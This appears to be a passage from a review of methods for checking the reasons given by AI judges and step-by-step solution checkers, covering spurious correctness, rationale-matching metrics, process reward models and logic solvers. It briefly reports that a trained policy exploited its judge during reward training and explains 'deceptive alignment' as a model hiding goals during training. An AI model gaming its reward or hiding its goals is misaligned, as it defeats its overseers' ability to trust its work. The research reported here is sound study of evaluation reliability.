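When GPT-4o gave just a verdict, it accepted only 2% to 4% of the buggy programs in these two benchmarks. Under the longer prompts it accepted none, but it also rejected most of the correct code.

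A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it, and any change in the verdict must come from the instructions. The longest prompt asks for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict is no, which may suggest that something is wrong with the code. On all three benchmarks, all five models rejected more correct code with this prompt than when asked only for a verdict. Asking for an explanation without a fix had less predictable effects, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs on every benchmark when asked this way.

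When a model gives its verdict first, its explanation can also contradict that verdict. This happened in 61 of GPT-4o's outputs, and in 93% of those GPT-4o rejected the program and then described it as correct. That would make sense if the model analyzed the code closely only after giving its verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly made the opposite error, approving programs and then describing faults in them.

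The explanations for rejecting correct programs contained checkable claims. Of 4,190 such explanations, 48% alleged an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would expose it, and 14% invented a requirement. Jin and Chen tried overturning these rejections by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix on tests. They reversed the verdict if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke the program. This reduced the share of correct MBPP programs that GPT-4o rejected from 88.7% to 40.0%. The method worked partly because each benchmark comes with its own tests, which a reviewer often doesn't have.

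### Recognising a bad reason for a right answer

Jin and Chen also checked whether models that correctly rejected a buggy program had identified the actual bug. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' explanations with the recorded type of bug. On HumanEval, the explanations matched for 59% of GPT-4o's correct rejections and 65% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Nearly all the explanations described the symptom correctly, but that is easy when the symptom is often just that the program gives the wrong output.

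The match rates probably understate how well the models understand the bugs, because they depend on sorting bugs into six broad types. In one example, a program that counts digits stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation correctly describes this error but counts as a mismatch because it classifies the bug as missing logic, while the benchmark classifies it as a wrong value.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, avoided this problem by specifying the fault in advance. They told a model to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with wrong reasoning, without hinting at the flaw. They then showed the result to the same model and asked whether the answer was correct but the reasoning "incorrect or misleading", counting "yes" as a success.

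The published scores are adjusted so that guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. The average over ten models was 0.58, which corresponds to saying yes 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as guessing. The scores for individual models are imprecise, with a standard error of 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.

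A model can score low without missing a flaw. If GPT-5 disobeyed the first instruction and wrote sound reasoning, "no" would be the right answer but would count as a failure. A model could also get full marks by always answering "yes". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate this tendency to agree from actually recognizing flaws.

The models did much worse at noticing omissions. In another version of the test, they wrote a correct answer but left a necessary step or fact out of the reasoning, and then had to say whether the reasoning was incomplete. They said yes about 46% of the time, for an average score of −0.08. The example in the instructions is flawed because its reasoning is complete. It chooses 11 as the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3, which settles the question. If models followed that example and wrote complete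 reasoning, "no" would again be the right answer but count as a failure. The low score also makes it unlikely that the models simply said yes to everything, since yes was the successful answer here too.

Both tests make detection easier than in ordinary judging, because the question names the kind of fault to look for. A judge choosing the better response gets no such prompt and can stop once it recognises the right answer. In addition, a model wrote the flaws on request, and they may be easier or harder to spot than the ones it makes unintentionally. The success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many unsound rationales a judge would accept in practice.

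Agreement between a model's writing and its later judgement does not make the model reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-consistency scores across all 12 of their tests with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The result also depended heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. In triage, for instance, models were often broadly right but left out safety warnings or the signs that a patient needs urgent care.

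## Comparing a judge's reasons with reference reasons

A rationale can leave out the decisive reason without containing a false statement, so checking its statements for errors won't reveal the omission. One way to detect it is to check the rationale against a reference rationale, which a person or a stronger model wrote for the same comparison. People can phrase the same reason in many ways, so researchers use a meta-judge (a language model that evaluates another judge's rationale) instead of a text search.

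### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

Wang and colleagues built their measure on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into atomic reasons, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and points on which the experts contradicted each other. It was also instructed to keep only faults, so a strength in one response is listed only if its absence from the other counts as a fault. The benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, split equally between general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. Each comparison has three to seven human reasons, with an average of 4.4.

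The judge under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Every judge must list the same number of reasons, such as five, so that none can raise its score by writing more. The meta-judge then scores each human reason from 0 to 1 by how well one of the judge's reasons matches it. A reason that names the same fault with the same key details earns 1, while one that calls a response illogical without showing where earns 0.

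Wang and colleagues call the resulting score rationale consistency:

$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}^{(k)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $s_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the match between human reason $i$ and the judge's reason $j$. The pairing $\pi$ uses each reason at most once, so a broad reason can't count several times. Suppose a judge's only relevant reason is that a response "breaks the rules on name and length", and this scores 0.75 against each of two human reasons in a list of four. The judge gets 0.75/4, or 19%, instead of the 38% it would get without the restriction.

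The request for Tips advertisements shows the measure at work. The experts preferred response B, and their comments became four reasons:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which they considered inappropriate in advertisements.
- A exceeds the limit of 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. The reasons from o3-mini included B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which promises ads under 100 characters. None of these matched a human reason, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. The larger o3 gave three reasons that did match: A breaks the limit, A never names Tips, and B omits the "play in advance" wording. It missed only the hashtags, so it scored 3 out of 4.

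Most of o3-mini's observations are accurate, so a checker that compared each one with the responses would find little wrong. The problem is what o3-mini left out. It mentioned that B claims to meet the limit, but did not establish that A breaks the limit. The example also shows a weakness of the measure, because o3 lost a quarter of the marks for not sharing an opinion about hashtags, which are common in social media advertising. The measure gives every human reason the same weight, whether it decided the verdict or, like the missing "in advance", counted against the response the experts preferred.

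### Scores for 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models, and the best scored only about 0.4, or fewer than two of the 4.4 human reasons on an average list. The limit of five reasons explains some of the shortfall, since a judge can recover at most five reasons from a list of seven. But most of the shortfall must have other causes, because the average list has fewer than five reasons.

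Models with higher accuracy generally recovered more human reasons, with some exceptions. Although o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower on reasons. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but also scored substantially lower on reasons.

Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict given for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the phrase usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide other goals. This test doesn't show whether a judge is pretending, because a judge that favours tidy headings would get the same low score without any hidden goal. "Spurious correctness" is therefore the better name for the test's result.

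Two checks supported the measure's reliability. When Wang and colleagues replaced the meta-judge, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, the scores hardly changed ($R^2=0.983$). They also found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the models' rankings and those on the creative-writing set, which other annotators had labelled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on creative writing, so the measure picks up some differences between subjects.

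The agreement between the two meta-judges shows that they match reasons in much the same way, but it doesn't test whether the human lists are good, because both used the same lists. The meta-judge's prompt also contains only the two lists of reasons, not the responses, so the meta-judge can't check whether the judge's claims are true. For example, a judge that covers every human reason in four points and makes up a fifth will still score 100%.

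### Right for a matching reason

Lai and colleagues apply a stricter test, which the judge's whole rationale either passes or fails. Their meta-judge receives the prompt, both responses, the reference rationale and the judge's rationale. It first identifies the factors that decided the verdict in the reference, then checks whether the judge identified them too. A rationale fails if it cites poor tone when the reference cites a mathematical error, even if both favor the same response. It also fails if it only makes a vague remark about detail.

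Three percentages come out of this. Label accuracy, $L$, is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Spurious correctness, $S$, is the share of the *correct* verdicts whose rationales fail. The fidelity score, $F$, is the share of all verdicts that are correct and have a rationale that passes, so

$$F=L\times(1-S)$$

RRM-32B, a specialised judge, is right on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts are spurious, meaning that it reached them without the reference's reasons. Its fidelity score, the share of all comparisons where it is right and has the reference's reasons, is 30.6%.

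| Judge (HelpSteer3) | Label accuracy | Spurious share of correct verdicts | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, non-thinking | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, non-thinking | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
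| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 72.8% | 44.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5% | 34.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B (specialised) | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B (specialised) | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| RRM-32B (specialised) | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Accuracy varies by only about seven points across the table, while the spurious share ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. The three specialised judges are about as accurate as the general models but have much higher spurious shares than the strongest of them. Outcome-only training may be partly responsible, but the table can't show this because the leading general models also differ from the specialised judges in size and overall ability. Specialisation alone doesn't determine the spurious share. RM-R1-Qwen-32B has a lower share than the general models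 GPT-OSS-120B and both versions of Qwen3-4B, and a far lower share than RRM-32B, which is the same size.

A thinking model reasons at length before it writes its answer. Lai and colleagues report that thinking reduces spurious correctness, and it did for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B on all three benchmarks. GPT-5's spurious share fell by almost half on HelpSteer3, even though its accuracy dropped slightly. They don't discuss an exception, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose thinking version was more accurate than its non-thinking version on every benchmark but also more often spuriously correct.

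The two studies score reasons differently, so their results can differ widely without contradicting each other. Wang and colleagues' best model recovered about 40% of the human reasons on HelpSteer3, while 88% of the thinking GPT-5's correct verdicts on data from the same source passed Lai and colleagues' test. A judge can pass that test by naming the decisive factors, even if it ignores everything else the experts noticed. Wang and colleagues give partial credit for each reason on the list, and they average over all comparisons, including those where the judge picked the wrong response. Neither figure therefore measures the percentage of rationales that are sound.

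### Clear reasons for a wrong verdict

A simpler test, which needs no reference rationale, is to check whether the judge's rationale supports its verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that the result is a poor indicator of whether the verdict is right.

PRIMEAPE is a benchmark of 2,205 comparisons in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. The researchers collected 125 English instructions and translated 20 of them into each of the other languages. Five models answered each instruction, which gave ten pairs of responses. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a short reason for each decision. A second person reviewed the work.

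Twelve AI judges then faced the same decisions. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the human labels most often, 68.8% of the time. This was barely better than always giving the most common label, which would score 66.0% because people called so many ties, including in 95% of the safety decisions. On a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 49.4 and the constant answer 28.3. Asking judges for reasons did not reliably improve this score, raising it by an average of 1.4 points when they assessed all five criteria together and lowering it by 1.5 points when they assessed each one separately.

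Members of the research team read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and tried to work out which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human label from 2%. Most of the remaining rationales were too unclear to call. The 2% is unsurprising, since a rationale that supports one verdict can hardly support another. When the judge's verdict was correct, the readers recovered it from 85% of the rationales, so the judges argued just as clearly for their wrong verdicts as for their correct ones.

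Comparing the judges' rationales with human ones did separate correct verdicts from wrong ones somewhat. Mikhailov and colleagues used a model trained to tell whether one text implies another, and estimated how strongly each judge's rationale implied the sentences in the human one. The average was 36% to 39% for correct verdicts and 21% to 23% for wrong ones. They did not check this measure against human readers, and they left out Yoruba because the model often made errors even on the human rationales in that language.

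A verdict counts as "wrong" here if it disagrees with a single annotator, whose work someone else reviewed. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable minority opinions. On 8.9% of the decisions, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and it differed from the human label. In more than half of those cases, the judges preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie.

Asking people which rationale they prefer cannot replace comparison with a reference. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of judges that assess recorded speech, found that listeners preferred one trained judge's rationales to another's, often because the preferred rationales seemed grounded in evidence. But listeners showed this preference mainly when at least one verdict on a particular quality was wrong, or when both judges picked the wrong overall winner.

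### Valid reasons that the reference leaves out

Sun and colleagues, who score rationales without a reference, object that a valid rationale can differ from the reference, and that a rationale resembling the reference can rest on unsupported claims. An example from Wang and colleagues shows how comparison with a reference can miss a valid reason. A user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Response A suggests the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have described himself as "mesmerized". Response B says it has no information about a Geoffrey Hurd and that no sources support the story about Howe.

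One of the experts noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas. Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, so he is a likely source of the confusion. GPT-5 dropped this remark from the reference list as extraneous. But when GPT-5 was the judge, it objected that A turned to Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd. This objection earned no credit because it matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100% because its other points covered all three human reasons, but a judge allowed fewer points would have lost marks for including it.

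The effect on scores could be large. Suppose there are 12 equally good reasons to prefer one response, the reference contains some of them, and a judge lists five of the 12 at random. On average, the judge will recover only 5/12, or 42%, of the reference reasons, which is about what the best models scored. With eight good reasons instead of 12, it would recover 63%. Some reasons are more obvious than others, so people and judges should overlap more than this, but a score of 0.4 still can't be interpreted without knowing how many valid reasons there are. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is easier to interpret because both were scored against the same lists. Missing reasons could explain that difference only if they affected one model much more than the other.

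### How much people's reasons differ

People who agree on an answer often disagree about why. The clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, a simpler task in which a person reads a short text and decides whether it supports a second statement, contradicts it or does neither. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted people's explanations into eight kinds, such as relying on background knowledge or noting that the text doesn't mention something. It then measured how similar the kinds of explanation used by four annotators were, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. When all four had chosen the same answer, the average was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another.

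Personal habit seems to explain some of this. In the dataset with the lower agreement, one annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 20% and 16%. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which introduced that dataset, reports 16 items, about 13% of the total, on which people chose the same label but explained it very differently.

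Even one person can give the same answer twice for different reasons. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators assess a statement first against a caption and later against the photograph the caption described. They examined 850 pairs of explanations, all for items on which the pattern of disagreement between annotators had changed. In 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason, and in 234 both stayed the same. The photograph added new information, so these results are weaker evidence about differences between people than Hong and colleagues' results are.

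None of these annotators was comparing two chatbot responses. Long responses give people more to notice, so their reasons might overlap even less, although a glaring error could draw everyone's attention. If one expert would recover only half of another's reasons, a judge that recovers 40% is already close to human agreement. Researchers can't measure human agreement with PRIMEAPE because only one annotator labelled each pair. They could measure it with HelpSteer3, which includes several experts' comments on each comparison, by scoring one expert's reasons against the others' with the same meta-judge.

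### When one model writes the reference and grades the match

Lai and colleagues' references depend much more on a model. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged several experts' comments into one rationale and had to treat the experts' findings as true. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference, record only which response was preferred, so Gemini received that preference as the correct answer and had to explain it. If it found no important difference between the responses, it was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the preference.

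Gemini-3-Pro therefore wrote these explanations to fit a known answer, and judges' rationales are suspect for the same reason. The problem is worst on PPE-Preference. When Gemini judged those pairs without seeing the answer, it agreed with the recorded preference only 62.7% of the time, so for more than a third of them it had to justify a choice it did not make. A judge that found the real reason for such a preference could fail because Gemini had given a different one.

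Gemini-3-Pro also graded the matches, including those for its own reasons. It had the lowest spurious share on all three benchmarks and the highest fidelity score on all but PPE-Preference, where Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest. Gemini-3-Pro may be the best judge, but it could also have gained from writing reasons that resemble its own references, or from giving higher grades to reasons written in its own style.

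Lai and colleagues defend the grading with a check against human annotators. They took 53 HelpSteer3 comparisons on which Qwen3-14B had reached the correct verdict and asked people whether its rationale was consistent with the reference. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against the human ones. F1 is high only if Gemini finds most of the cases that people identified and raises few false alarms. The score is good, but it should be compared with that of a grader that passes everything. Gemini passed 60% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on the full benchmark. If people passed the same share and F1 measures how well Gemini identifies matches, a grader that passed everything would score 0.75.

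The check supports Gemini's ability to match reasons, but not the correctness of the references, which the annotators took as given. It also covered only Qwen's rationales, so it didn't test whether Gemini favours its own. This is somewhat concerning because Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured responses from their own model family by 5 to 11 points in nine of the 12 pairings they tested, though preferences between rationales could differ. In Lai and colleagues' results, Gemini-2.5-Pro had a spurious share of 12.4% on HelpSteer3, slightly higher than the thinking GPT-5's 11.7%, so belonging to the same family as the matching model gave it no obvious advantage.

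The likely bias mainly affects Gemini-3-Pro's own place in the ranking. It can't easily explain why RRM-32B's spurious share is five times that of GPT-5 with thinking, because neither is a Gemini model.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can justify the same preference, but they argue that this matters little in practice. If valid reasons varied widely, they argue, strong models from other companies would often fail to match Gemini's references, and they rarely fail. This is some evidence for their view, but models can also converge because they share habits. In PRIMEAPE, the verdicts of the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people's verdicts (0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody has yet shown whether the same is true of reasons. Both Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues nevertheless trained judges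 to match their references, so the judges also learn any shared mistakes in those references.

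## Checking a solution step by step with trained models, logic solvers and code

A reference written by a model can contain that model's mistakes, but a checker can test some kinds of reasoning without a reference, by going through a solution trace and testing whether each calculation is correct and each conclusion follows. Researchers have developed these checkers mainly for mathematics and tested them on solution traces, not on judges' rationales. But rationales also contain calculations and inferences, which the same tools could check.

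### Labels from people and labels from sampling

A process reward model learns from examples of good and bad steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), people labeled the steps. This took 800,000 labels for only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model was much better at picking the best of several solutions than a model trained only on final answers. However, few developers can afford to label harder and more varied problems this way.

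*Math-Shepherd*, also from 2023, replaced the human labellers with sampling. The method needs a problem with a known answer. It takes a solution up to and including step $a_i$, has a model finish the solution $M$ times, and scores the step by the share of these continuations that reach the known answer:

$$\widehat{Q}(a_i)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. If 6 of 8 continuations end in the right answer, the step's score is 0.75.

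A wrong step can get that score too. Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 12 pens at £3 each with £6 off the bill, and the step is "12 × 3 = 38". If the model redoes the multiplication correctly in six of the eight continuations and answers £30, the wrong step scores 0.75. A correct step in a very hard problem can score 0 because the model never reaches the right answer from there.

The usual way of turning the score into a label accepts even more wrong steps, because it calls a step good if even one continuation succeeds. Sampling more continuations therefore makes the label worse, even though it improves the estimate of the score. If the model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the mistake has a 57% chance of being labelled good with 8 continuations ($1-0.9^8$) and an 81% chance with 16.

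### How ProcessBench scores a checker

Most of these checkers report results on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of 3,400 solutions. Of these, 400 are for school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are for harder problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (*NCV*, 2025). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none, and the checker has to do the same. The task stops at the first error because it is often unclear whether a later step that builds on a mistake is itself wrong.

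If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and $b$ is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Despite its name, this score differs from the standard F1 score. It stays low unless both shares are high, so a checker that passes every solution scores 0. The Math-Shepherd model finds the first error in 32.4% of flawed GSM8K solutions and passes 91.7% of the flawless ones. Its score is 47.9, while the plain average of the two shares is 62.

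### StepWiser

The Math-Shepherd model gives each step a score without an explanation. Xiong and colleagues' StepWiser judge writes an analysis of a step before ruling on it.

Many methods split a solution at every blank line, which often separates a sentence such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, and a judge can do little with either half. Xiong and colleagues first had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into larger chunks, each with a single purpose and an unbroken line of reasoning. A new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. They kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly, and trained the policy on them to mark its own chunks. The 7-billion-parameter policy's solutions went from an average of 9.9 steps to 6.8, while its accuracy on MATH500 stayed at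 73.3%.

They then sampled 16 continuations from each chunk and compared three ways of labelling it. The first is the usual rule, which calls a chunk good if at least one continuation succeeds. The second divides the success rate after the chunk by the rate before it and calls the chunk good if the ratio is above a threshold, such as 0.8. If every continuation succeeds before "12 × 3 = 38" and three quarters succeed after it, the ratio is 0.75 and the false step is labelled bad. A chunk that lowers the rate from 60% to 55% has a ratio of 0.92 and is still labelled good. The third adjusts the success rate after the chunk by how much the chunk changed the chance that the best of several attempts would succeed.

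In training, the judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes its analysis, and rules the new chunk positive or negative. Its reward is 1 if the ruling matches the label and 0 otherwise. StepWiser supervises every step of the policy's reasoning but trains the judge's own reasoning only on whether the final ruling is correct. The labels also had to be balanced. With a smaller policy, 70.2% of the labels under the single-success rule were positive, so a judge could earn a high reward by approving nearly everything.

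| Judge with 7 billion parameters (average ProcessBench score) | Any success | Ratio | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a ruling only, trained on fixed examples | 38.9 | 35.7 | 39.7 |
| Writes an analysis first, trained by reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 |

The two rows differ in both the analysis and the training method, but Xiong and colleagues also tested these changes separately. With the ratio labels, a judge trained by reinforcement learning without a written analysis scored 47.9, so the training method and the analysis each added about 12 points. For a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the analysis added only 2 points. When that small judge learned to write analyses from a fixed set of examples instead of by reinforcement learning, it scored 23.1, slightly below the 24.1 of the judge that gave only a ruling. Writing out reasons seems to help mainly when the underlying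 model already reasons well and is trained by reinforcement learning. ProcessBench scores only the rulings, so these results don't show whether the analyses are true.

The judge can also guide the policy as the policy writes. If the judge rejects a chunk, the policy discards it and tries again, up to five times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.9% using the best judge that gave only rulings. Producing the labels takes the most computation, with the sampling taking about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

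### Training without known answers

Sampling continuations works only if someone already knows the answer. Rahman and colleagues removed this requirement by having Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times without seeing the answer. The majority ruling on each step became its label. For each solution, they then picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the selected checks.

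The trained model scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 after training on a single check per solution and 66.4 after training on checks by a verifier that knew the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain the 66.4 score by saying that the known answer misleads the verifier, which then approves flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejects sound steps in those that don't. This is plausible, but a gap of 1.1 points is weak evidence for it. On 788 steps that they labelled themselves, the majority rulings matched their labels 89% of the time, against 76% for single checks. This supports voting, but doesn't test whether knowing the answer misleads the verifier.

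The same figures show the limits of voting. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right about any step, a majority of 16 would be right about 99% of the time. The majority was actually right 89% of the time, which suggests that the verifier makes many of the same mistakes in every check, though some of the researchers' labels may also be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues trained a second version that explains each ruling. It scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, slightly below the version without explanations. The apparent conflict with StepWiser's results may come from the training method. Rahman and colleagues trained their judges on fixed examples, and StepWiser's small judge also gained nothing from writing an analysis when trained that way.

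The explaining version nevertheless worked better as a reward. Rahman and colleagues used each version to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, rewarding a solution if the judge's overall verdict was favourable. The policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with the explaining judge, 44.1% with the other judge, and 43.9% with a reward that compared final answers with the answer key. The policy trained with the explaining judge beat the answer-key policy on all six benchmarks, although its lead on each of the two AIME tests amounts to one question out of 30. Like Razin and colleagues' work, this suggests that a judge's benchmark score is a poor predictor of its value as a reward. Rahman and colleagues also had to counter ways the policy exploited the judge.

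Other attempts to work without step labels have had mixed results. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports scores 8 to 14 points higher than a prompted judge's on the parts of ProcessBench. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on machine-made labels scored very low, and a model trained with large-scale step labels scored best overall.

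### Results on harder solutions

More recent checkers do much better on ProcessBench. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both halves of the score for a range of models. These are the figures for Omni-MATH, the last and generally hardest of the four parts, with the average score over all four.

| Checker | First error found in flawed solutions | Flawless solutions passed | Average score, all four parts |
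|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (general model) | 28.2% | 90.5% | 58.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini (general model) | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

When GPRM judges a step, it is given its own earlier rulings and the steps that follow. The later steps help because reasoning models often try an approach, find a problem and backtrack. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a checker without the later steps marked the wrong step as the error in 37.6% of cases, and adding them reduced this to 15.7%. GPRM-14B still wrongly flags more than a fifth of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, so a reward that rejects every flagged solution would reject those too. It also scores 12 points below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024.

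ProcessBench is now too easy as a test of whether a checker notices that a solution contains an error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured this separately from whether the checker finds the exact step. Taking the majority of eight attempts, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 96.2% on ProcessBench for judging whether a solution contained an error and 84.7% for finding the exact step. Wu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the benchmark's solutions, which come from models that don't reason at length and make more elementary mistakes. On their own benchmark, which uses solutions from stronger models, gpt-oss-120b's scores fell to 75.6% and 57.9%. Their trained checker, OPV-32B, scored 83.1% and 71.9% there, but it had the advantage of being trained on expert labels collected in the same way as the benchmark's.

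Wu and colleagues also used their checker on a public training set whose solutions had passed only a check of the final answer. They estimate that 7.0% of the solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

*Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), is an even harder benchmark. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. Under their strict grading, a step also counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or uses a result without proper support.

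Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell to 2.5, and GPT-5, the best of the 29 models, scored only 69.7. Stronger models have appeared since, but the solutions that need checking have presumably improved too.

Pandit and colleagues report that the weak checkers fail because they mark nearly every step as correct. Their published averages imply that, when judging each step separately, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted about 90% and caught about 22%. These miss rates fit the worry that learned checkers reward text that looks like good mathematics, since frontier models write fluent proofs even when they are wrong. But the checkers could also be missing errors because the mathematics is too hard for them.

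*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,595 solutions in science and logic and found that process reward models tend to overlook errors, while general language models tend to report errors that aren't there. Both did markedly worse than they do in mathematics. In biology, 43.5% of the errors in the solutions were false beliefs about the world, which require a source to correct, while in most of the logic sets nearly all the errors were faulty inferences.

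### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver can check for faulty inferences by proof instead of relying on a model's opinion. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each step of a solution into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about the properties and relations of objects, including statements about "all" or "some" of them. A solver called Z3 then tests whether the step follows from what the solution has already established.

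In this constructed case, a text states that Moby is a whale and that all mammals breathe air. The solution concludes that Moby breathes air. In logical notation, with $m$ for Moby, this becomes

$$\text{Whale}(m),\qquad \forall x\,\big(\text{Mammal}(x)\rightarrow \text{BreathesAir}(x)\big)\qquad\therefore\ \text{BreathesAir}(m)$$

The solver first tests for contradiction by searching for a case in which the two premises and the conclusion are all true. It finds one, so the step is consistent with the premises. It then tests for entailment by searching for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds one again, because the premises don't rule out a whale that isn't a mammal and doesn't breathe air. The step therefore doesn't follow from the premises.

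At this point, VeriCoT prompts the language model for a missing premise, which can come from the question, a supplied document or common sense. The model might return "all whales are mammals", or $\forall x\,(\text{Whale}(x)\rightarrow\text{Mammal}(x))$. VeriCoT checks that the new premise is consistent with the others and repeats the entailment test. The premises now entail that Moby, being a whale, is a mammal and therefore breathes air, so the step passes. The output lists the added premise with its origin so a reader can decide whether to accept it. If a later step claimed that Moby does not breathe air, the solver would report a contradiction.

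A step fails VeriCoT's check if it contradicts what is already established, if it lacks supporting premises, or if the model cannot translate it into logic. In one tax-law solution, the words "there might be jurisdictional implications" caused a translation failure because VeriCoT's logic cannot express possibility. After receiving the error, the model deleted the sentence and the solution passed.

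The solver can also find conflicts that are easy to overlook. One biomedical solution said that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later that drugs made of very large molecules can pass through them. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so the two statements contradicted each other.

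Feng, Weir and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions to logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA). The last column here is derived from their published figures.

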